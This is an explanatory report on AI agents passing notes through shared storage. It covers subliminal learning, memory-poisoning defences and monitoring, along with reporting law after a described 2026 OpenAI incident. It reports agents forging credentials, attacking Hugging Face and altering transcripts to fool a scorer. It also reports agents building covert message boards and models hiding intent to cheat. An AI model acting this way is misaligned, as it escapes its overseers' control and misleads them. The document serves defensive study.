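Training can also pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning in a paper of that name. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

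The same thing happened with a teacher that the researchers had misaligned by training it to write insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers more often than students of ordinary teachers.

The teacher and student generally had to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Suppose a little training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. To a first approximation, its outputs change by *J*Δ, where *J* describes how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η toward the teacher's outputs, and a squared difference measures the error, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

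Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0,

so the student cannot move in a direction opposed to the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers one small step, while real training takes many. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, and the argument no longer applies.

The preference did not pass on when the researchers put the number lists into a model's context window instead of training the model on them. There is therefore no known reason to expect an agent to pick up another agent's hidden traits by reading a file of its figures. The risk arises when a company trains a new model on text that its older agents wrote, especially if both models descend from the same weights.

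Later work suggests the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of it to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different words or digits. Small changes, such as rephrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

There is no evidence that OpenAI's agents acquired their note-leaving this way, and rewarded practice is a simpler explanation. The finding is more relevant to OpenAI's planned remedy, which is to get better at filtering out AI-written training text that could introduce misaligned behavior and to test the models it uses as teachers. A filter that looks for suspicious content would have passed the owl lists, but testing the teacher would have revealed its preference.

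### Clearing files and changing weights

Deleting a note keeps agents that have not yet read it from getting its answers, methods and encouragement. Where agents copy what they see, this can greatly change their behavior without retraining. Vaid's agents, for example, cheated at rates of both 4% and 94% with the same weights.

Deleting notes doesn't remove an agent's tendency to write new ones. OpenAI's rebuilt package store was empty on 6 July, and within three days agents had started a new message board there. OpenAI says it had trained these agents during the weeks when the first board existed, so they may have carried the habit in their weights. But they also faced many impossible tasks, had long budgets and could write where others could read, and those conditions might have led a model without the habit to start a board too. Running a model from before May on the same tasks, with the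 same empty store, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Removing an outside source after training may also be too late. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) found that models kept biases learned from an outside source during training, such as brand preferences, even when they no longer consulted that source.

Retraining can make new instances less likely to leave or trust notes, but it does not remove the old notes, and a model that did not get the new training can still use them. A company that wants to end an exchange of notes therefore has to deal with both the files and the model weights.

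OpenAI plans to add rewards for aligned behavior throughout training, to set thresholds for stepping in during a run, and to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels. Such training can go wrong if it punishes only what a monitor sees. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. A penalty for visible notes could similarly teach agents to disguise them as ordinary files.

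Instructions can also change behavior while the weights stay the same. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The tests did not measure note-leaving, but they show that a habit reinforced in training may not appear in every setting. A developer who checks for a habit only under product instructions could therefore miss it in research runs, where these agents wrote their notes.

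## Who may write, read and delete in shared storage

Unlike retraining, which changes what agents tend to do, permissions limit what they can do with shared storage. A team that wants its agents to share notes has to decide who may write and read them, and how long to keep them. *Agent memory*, a 2026 guide from an industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), adds further questions, such as how a newer note replaces an older one and what deletion means once other agents have summarised a note. The guide is advice, not a formal standard, and AAIF says the evidence on shared memory still comes more from research and early systems than from established practice.

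### Separate storage and credentials

The simplest protection is to give each run its own storage and credentials, so that its notes cannot reach other agents and the access log shows which run did what. Separate credentials help only if the store rejects every write made without credentials. When OpenAI withdrew its agents' shared credentials in July, the agents could still leave messages because the package store let them create folders without credentials.

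Separate stores also prevent useful sharing. In the Tampere experiment, partners with private stores could not solve their joint problem. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by running the MINJA attack on a medical agent whose users shared one memory. Giving each user a separate memory stopped the attack completely, but it also removed 71.4% of the memories that the agent would have retrieved for harmless questions.

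A compromise is to share some notes with a team and others with a whole organisation, but the permission rules have to cover every way of reaching the data. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on MemClaw, their own commercial memory service, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The service kept different customers' data apart. But when an agent asked for an entry by its identifier, the software checked only which customer the agent belonged to, so the agent could read entries meant for other agents of the same customer. Only a test of the live service revealed this gap, which the developers fixed during the study.

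### Names and signatures

When agents share storage, readers need to know who wrote each note. MemClaw's software identifies the writer and discards any name that an agent supplies. Margalit and colleagues built 50 chains of notes derived from other notes, each four levels deep, and could trace all of them to the right writers.

Cryptographic signatures let a reader check who wrote a note without trusting the storage, but on OpenAI's message board anyone could publish a key under any name. A company can prevent this by issuing the keys itself, but it then has to keep them safe. According to OpenAI, on 13 July agents obtained the package store's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials.

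An entry with a genuine signature can also contain an attacker's text. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested three scripted attacks against a memory that accepted only signed entries. The signatures stopped the attack in which an unknown writer added poisoned entries, but not the other two. In one of those, the agent read a hostile document, summarised it and signed the summary. The signature correctly named the agent, but nothing in the entry showed that its content came from the document.

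Signatures add almost no delay. Signing and storing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took less than 0.1, whereas a call to a large model takes at least 100 milliseconds.

### A note is information, not an order

AAIF distinguishes between sources (such as a web page), memories (such as an agent's note about that page) and approved instructions. Storing a note does not make it an instruction. An agent that follows this rule can use facts from a note, but it looks for the user's own message before treating a change as approved. Philip Ward's invented decision would have failed that check, and so would the "GO" that one of OpenAI's agents took as authorisation.

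A model can forget the rule or be persuaded to break it, so some designs enforce it in the software around the model. They draw on the integrity model that Kenneth Biba published at the MITRE Corporation in 1977. Biba's rules keep less trusted data from influencing actions that require more trusted data, whereas confidentiality rules keep sensitive data from people who aren't allowed to see it (*SPA*, 2026).

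*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies two of Biba's rules to agents. An agent that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level, and no agent may write to anything above its own level. If *i* stands for the level of trust, the first rule is

*i*(agent after reading) = min(*i*(agent), *i*(note)).

Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, follow a forged invoice through a system of this kind. The invoice tells the reader to use a certain bank account for all future payments. An agent reads it and saves a summary, to which the software attaches a label:

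| Part of the label | Value for the summary |
|---|---|
| Owner | The agent that wrote it |
| Scope | The tasks and sessions that may use it |
| Origins | The invoice |
| Authority | Evidence, the lowest level |

The user's messages have the highest level, Policy. A note gets the lowest level of anything the agent used to write it, so even if the user had asked for the summary, its level would be Evidence, the lower of Policy and Evidence.

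Weeks later, a new run retrieves the summary and tries to pay the account. The software checks where the account number came from, finds only the summary and refuses the payment unless the user approves it. It does so even if the model treats the invoice as genuine. If the user had typed the account number, the payment would have gone through.

The drawback of this strictness is that accurate notes also start at the lowest level. Hu and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted source because hostile text can influence whatever it writes. The user therefore has to approve any note that should carry more weight. The system exists only as a design, and its developers plan to measure how often it would interrupt the user.

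The rule blocks too much when software applies it to a whole context window, because one untrusted page then lowers the agent's level for everything that follows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Ouyang and Hou tried 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A check on the whole context allowed none of them. A check on each value, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed nine, some after it replaced an attacker's value with a trusted one. It still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

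These checks restrict what agents can do, but they don't stop agents from believing false information. The mistaken warning about a strict scorer spread across OpenAI's message board, and agents spent days on it without needing anyone's permission.

### What labels cost

Li and colleagues' system, SAFE-Mem, gives each stored claim three labels: kind, authority and scope. The kind describes what the claim would do if the agent adopted it, on a scale from description to permission. The authority is the strongest kind that the claim's source can establish, and the scope is the set of people the claim covers. The agent treats a claim as the weaker of its kind and its authority. A web page can establish only a description, so if a page says the user has approved a supplier, the agent can report what the page says but cannot treat it as approval.

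The software assigns authority to a text according to how it arrived, regardless of any claims it contains. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) also keeps a note's origin in system records outside the note, because an attacker could otherwise write "approved by the user" into the text.

Li and colleagues compared SAFE-Mem with other defences on about 3,000 attacks and on 249 genuine requests to remember something. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra:

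| Defence | Attacks that worked | Requests remembered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares memories with one another | 13.1% | 70.3% |
| TMA-NM, which withholds everything derived from outside text | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% |

A-MemGuard checks for agreement among memories, which an attacker can fake. On the older GPT-4o-mini, attacks against it succeeded 68.1% of the time with five reworded copies of the hostile text, compared with 36.0% with three. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes TMA-NM, which raises a note's authority only when at least two independent parties support it. TMA-NM stopped as many attacks as SAFE-Mem but lost nine in ten of the things users had asked it to keep, because most of those requests arrived with outside text.

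SAFE-Mem had better recall than the unprotected system partly because it also stores and searches notes differently. Comparing SAFE-Mem with and without the label check is a better way to measure how much the labels reduce recall. In a test of recall from long conversations, with no attacks, the check lowered accuracy by just under four percentage points, from 64.9% to 61.3% on GPT-5.6 Terra and from 58.4% to 54.6% on GPT-4o-mini.

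The medical agent with shared memory still wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of the targeted questions. None of that code ran, because the software rejected any patient number that came only from another user's entries. SAFE-Mem removed 2.0% of the memories retrieved for harmless questions, far less than separate storage did.

The system has weaknesses. When a document only suggested something about the user, the agent still stated it as fact about half the time, compared with 5% under TMA-NM. A false claim on a web page also remains available as a description of that page. If an attacker persuades a user to save a claim, it gains the user's authority.

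Labels can also wear off as agents rewrite notes. Ouyang and Hou's system can have a model estimate how strongly each new note depends on the previous one, and pass on the "untrusted" label only if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. By the fifth, it is

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the system drops the label and treats the note as trusted. A lower threshold would keep the label for longer, but would also spread it to notes that contain little from the untrusted source.

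### Review before a note becomes a standing instruction

Someone has to decide which notes become instructions for every later agent. In UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of 2026 course slides, the agent proposes where to record a lesson and the developer reviews anything that will affect future work. The slides recommend an automatic test as the first choice, because agents don't need to read a rule if the project's own tests can catch violations of it. The instruction file is only for what an agent must know before its first action in every session.

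A reviewer needs to see more than the note. In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the software shows the exact text, its source and the user's original request. Approval lets the agent reuse that exact value with one tool. The approval does not expire and isn't tied to a purpose, so a bank account that the user approved for one invoice would still be approved for the next.

Reviewing everything alone takes a lot of attention. PerMIT lets users share the work, and once enough of them have approved a note, it becomes available to everyone without further review. Suppose a note needs ten approvals, an attacker controls three of them, and each honest reviewer misses a bad note half the time. The chance that all seven honest reviewers miss it is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

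That figure holds only if reviewers make mistakes independently. If all seven are copies of one model and make the same mistake, the chance is 50%. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that such shared errors raise the risk, and they recommend using reviewers from different models and users. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing approvals reduced the number each user had to give by 38%.

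### Expiry dates and readable notes

An expiry date protects later agents from notes that nobody maintains. UT Austin advises teams to delete a handover note, which records a task's status and next steps, when the task is finished, and to keep only the lessons that should change future work. A fixed date is cruder because it removes facts that are still true and doesn't help when a fact changes before that date. Supabase's file, for example, was wrong as soon as its dashboard moved to a new version of React. For notes about code, updating the note in the same change as the code is safer.

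Agents cannot reliably spot an outdated note. AAIF cites the STALE benchmark, in which later evidence makes a memory invalid without directly contradicting it. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55.2% accuracy. Expiry dates do little against a fast unsanctioned channel. Agents on DSEWiki used one another's answers within minutes, long before most expiry dates would have taken effect.

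Developers can also require notes in plain language, so that people can check them. Full sentences take up more of the context window than the compressed folder names on OpenAI's message board, but few people could have read those names without help. Even in plain language, there can be too many notes for people to check. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read the 70,000 messages and files on the July board.

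AI models can help read the notes, but Fortune (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July board, found the models' analysis often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Limiting how many notes each run may leave might therefore help human reviewers as much as clearer wording would.

### History and the dilemma of deletion

An append-only store keeps every version of a note, so no agent can secretly rewrite an earlier agent's note. Some formats also show whether anyone has altered an entry, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that these formats cannot show whether the content is harmful.

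When shared storage keeps old statements, an agent may retrieve one along with its replacement and have no way to choose between them. MemClaw marks older statements as superseded, but Margalit and colleagues found that its near-duplicate filter could reject a correction before the service compared it with the original. UT Austin's slides describe using two files instead. Agents always load the instruction file, which contains only current rules, and search a dated history file when they need to know the reason for a rule.

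Leaving harmful notes in a shared store lets agents go on using them, but wiping the store also destroys useful knowledge and the evidence of what happened. Investigators could not recover some of the pages that DSEWiki's moderator had deleted, for example.

An operator can resolve part of the dilemma by removing the agents' access without deleting the data. OpenAI did this with its old package store in July, which preserved the evidence, but agents also lost access to any accurate, harmless notes.

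Hu and colleagues' design would let a user withdraw one source at a time. Each source has a counter that starts at 0, and every note derived from it records the current count. If a user reports an invoice as forged, the invoice's counter goes up to 1. A summary derived from it earlier still has a recorded count of 0, so the software stops treating the summary as trusted the next time an agent retrieves it. Nobody has to find every copy, and the text remains available as evidence. But this works only within a system that keeps complete records of origin, so it can't invalidate a summary that an agent has posted on a public wiki.

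If a complaint were enough to delete a note, attackers could have good notes removed. PerMIT therefore flags a disputed note and stops its promotion while a panel of up to 31 later users votes on it. In PerMIT's main tests, 20 votes in favor cleared the note, and 12 against removed it from the shared collection.

Sometimes the data itself must be deleted, for example when a note contains a password. Deleting the original note is not enough, because summaries, search indexes and other agents' memories may still contain the data. AAIF cites GateMem, a benchmark that tests usefulness, access control and forgetting together at 2,218 points in simulated conversations. None of the systems tested did well on all three.

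### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's remedies are mainly meant to prevent unsanctioned channels and to catch any that still appear. High-risk code written by its models must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these machines can still reach, a category that included the package store.

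The second measure is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which AI systems check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI now requires it in all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff who had correctly identified the message board let the run continue. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behavior staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents or runs.

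OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and is rewarding them for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. A broken task of this kind led to the first message board. These measures have slowed the company's research. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

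OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after improving its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behavior involved, so the estimate is better evidence that they can recognise a repeat of July than of how they would handle a channel nobody has seen before. Fortune argues that Greenblatt's experience calls the plan into question, since it relies on AI models to judge other models' reasoning. However, raising an alarm is easier than reconstructing a week of events, because a monitor only has to flag one suspicious passage for a person to start looking.

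## Disclosure, investigation and liability

OpenAI's new monitors alert the company's own staff. Whether OpenAI must also tell anyone outside the company depends mostly on how much harm results. The EU, California and New York have laws on reporting AI incidents, but none of these laws makes an unsanctioned channel between agents reportable in itself.

### Which incidents a developer must report

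Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

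- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The reporting deadlines for these models come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed. The Act itself sets no number of days. The code gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission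 of wrongdoing.

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers need to mention near misses only when they report a related serious incident. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May would by itself have counted as a near miss at most, so the code would not have required a report about it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most categories of incident require an actual death, injury or catastrophe, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category excludes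 deception during a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

The agents that altered their own transcripts in July came closest to that category. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exclusion for deception tests might not apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and a regulator would have to show that this both subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring and made a catastrophe more likely. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that no transparency law passed in the US so far would cover events like those on the wiki.

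New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover any of the 2026 events. Its final version closely follows California's law, so the shorter deadline may bring faster reports but not many more of them.

### Models that never leave the company

An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act probably did not cover the attack. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the duties in Article 55 apply to models already on the market. The law firm AKD's guide, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes a similar exception in the definition of a general-purpose model. Küsters considers this a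 structural gap because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

The rules could still cover models that have not been released. The code calls for reports on serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Commission's guidelines date the start of that lifecycle to the main pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can apply to a model used only for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights in the EU. The lifecycle argument is strongest for a model that a company later releases, and much weaker for a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

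The code is easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI has released that model. Sol agents were a small minority in the attack, but OpenAI says they reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, the code's five-day deadline for a serious breach would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

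SB 53 is clearer about unreleased models. It applies to any company that has begun training a model above a set amount of computation, whether or not the model is available to the public. Large developers must also give California summaries of the risks from their internal use of such models. The attack on Hugging Face could escape the European law because the main model was unreleased, and SB 53 because nobody was hurt.

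### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at the Black Hat conference |
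| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| 4 September | Reuters reports the activity on DSEWiki |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that the wiki agents were its own |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has received a report on the wiki |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a disclosure framework and six more incidents |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) is the source for the contact on 17 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of learning that its agents had attacked the company. The delay came earlier, because staff had not acted on the warnings in May and June. A reporting deadline would do little to prevent such a delay, since it starts only when the developer learns of the attack.

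OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki after learning of it. According to Nolan, employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them not to speak. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not address the complaint about executives. The EU code commits OpenAI not to retaliate against staff who take such concerns to the authorities.

Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who found the wiki messages, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported them immediately. OpenAI replied that the episode resembled other cases of misalignment it had already disclosed. It also wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*.

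The Next Web objects that OpenAI had already signed one standard, the EU code, but concedes that the wiki incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The moderator's lost evenings and the end of open editing were real harm, but would be hard to call serious harm to property. The other category that could have applied was hacking, but OpenAI disputed that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to that.

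OpenAI reported the wiki to the Commission anyway. Neither side has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil, and a Commission spokesperson would not give its date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, it is unclear whether OpenAI filed before or after the story broke. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has not announced any action.

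Even a prompt report would not have reached the wiki's owner or the public, because reports under the code go to the authorities. Data protection law can require a company to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but that duty would not cover a message board full of wage statistics.

Congress learned less than the Commission did. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI in a letter whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

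State prosecutors can demand evidence without a reporting law. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that makes companies publish what their engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did.

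### The framework OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its framework eleven days after promising it. Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports deadlines of six business days for cases ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

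Several of the first six incidents involved notes:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into the summaries of its own context, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Agents in separate training attempts exchanged requests and answers through the package store.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that others could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

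The framework can include incidents that caused no measurable harm, which the EU code largely leaves out. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six incidents as behavior observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date one pair of uploads to October and January, which suggests OpenAI noticed at least the October case long after it happened.

The framework might not have led to earlier disclosure of the wiki incident. OpenAI generally puts complex cases that involve third parties on the slowest track, and the wiki belonged to a third party. OpenAI can issue an early notice in such cases, but it can also delay the details for legal or security reasons. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no common standard. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI decides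 which track each case belongs on, and outsiders cannot check that decision for incidents they don't know about.

### METR's proposal and the first investigation

Soon after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, METR proposed that AI companies record such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Under the proposal, outside researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 cases at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

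Investigators would ask what the agents did and why, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training. They might, for example, remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears.

Wijk and colleagues agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July for an investigation that was much narrower:

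| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, many with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search for causes in training | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgment on the planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |
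| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI set the period the investigators examined as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the first notes, in May, and the agents' break-in at OpenAI's research cluster, which continued until 19 July. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of the model they needed for the analysis.

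OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except in places marked in the text. One marked passage was about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

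Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made real independence impossible. He compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned" about the limited scope. Wildeford's complaint about time is fair, since the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. His comparison to destroyed wreckage is weaker, because they had a copy of the July board.

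David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate. More days on site would not solve this problem. Küsters points to aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights and do not need the manufacturer's invitation.

Wijk and colleagues call their work an "excellent precedent". That is reasonable for access, since OpenAI shared the agents' raw reasoning and let the investigators return for more data. The terms set a much weaker precedent, because OpenAI chose the dates and could have refused the later visits. Another company could refuse an investigation altogether.

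### Who pays when an agent acts on another agent's note

Suppose company A's agent wrongly writes on a public wiki that the archive folder of a popular accounting program holds only temporary copies. Weeks later, company B's agent needs disk space, reads the note and deletes the folder, which contained the only copies of a customer's invoices. No law was written for this situation, so a court would apply general rules about carelessness, defective products and websites that host other people's text.

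The customer would probably seek compensation from B first. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. B's contract with the customer may limit what B owes. Otherwise, much would depend on whether B took reasonable care, for example by keeping backups or requiring approval before its agent deleted anything.

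B might then try to recover the money from A, which would be harder. Courts are often reluctant to hold someone liable for financial losses that a careless statement causes a stranger, because a public statement can have any number of readers. A would also argue that B broke the chain of causation by letting its agent trust an anonymous page. B could answer that agents routinely act on what they read, so A should have expected this. Agents on DSEWiki did act on what they read, which strengthens B's answer.

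If an employee of A had planted the note to cause damage, B would have a much stronger case. A harmful note that no person intended is harder to deal with, because laws on fraud and computer crime generally require human intent. The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed judging AI systems by objective standards of behavior and holding the people and companies behind them responsible. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil goes further, arguing for strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, which would make a developer pay even if it had been careful. Critics usually object that strict liability would also burden companies that had done everything reasonable. In this example, a court would still have to divide the loss between A's side and B's.

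The developer of either model could face a claim for a defective product. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. A person who lost family photographs might therefore have a claim, but a business that lost invoices would not. If the agent ran on a model still in training, as the agents on DSEWiki may have done, there may be no product on the market, and the developer would face any claim as the agent's operator.

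The wiki's owner has the strongest protection. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what others post. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host unless it knows of illegal content and fails to act. A wrong statement about a folder is not normally illegal. A company whose own agents share an internal store is in a different position because it controls both the agents and the storage.

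None of these rules could help B until it found out who ran the agent that wrote the note. As on DSEWiki, the public traces alone might not prove who that was. B's logs might prove that its agent had read the note, but only A, or the company hosting A's agent, would have the records to show where the note came from.
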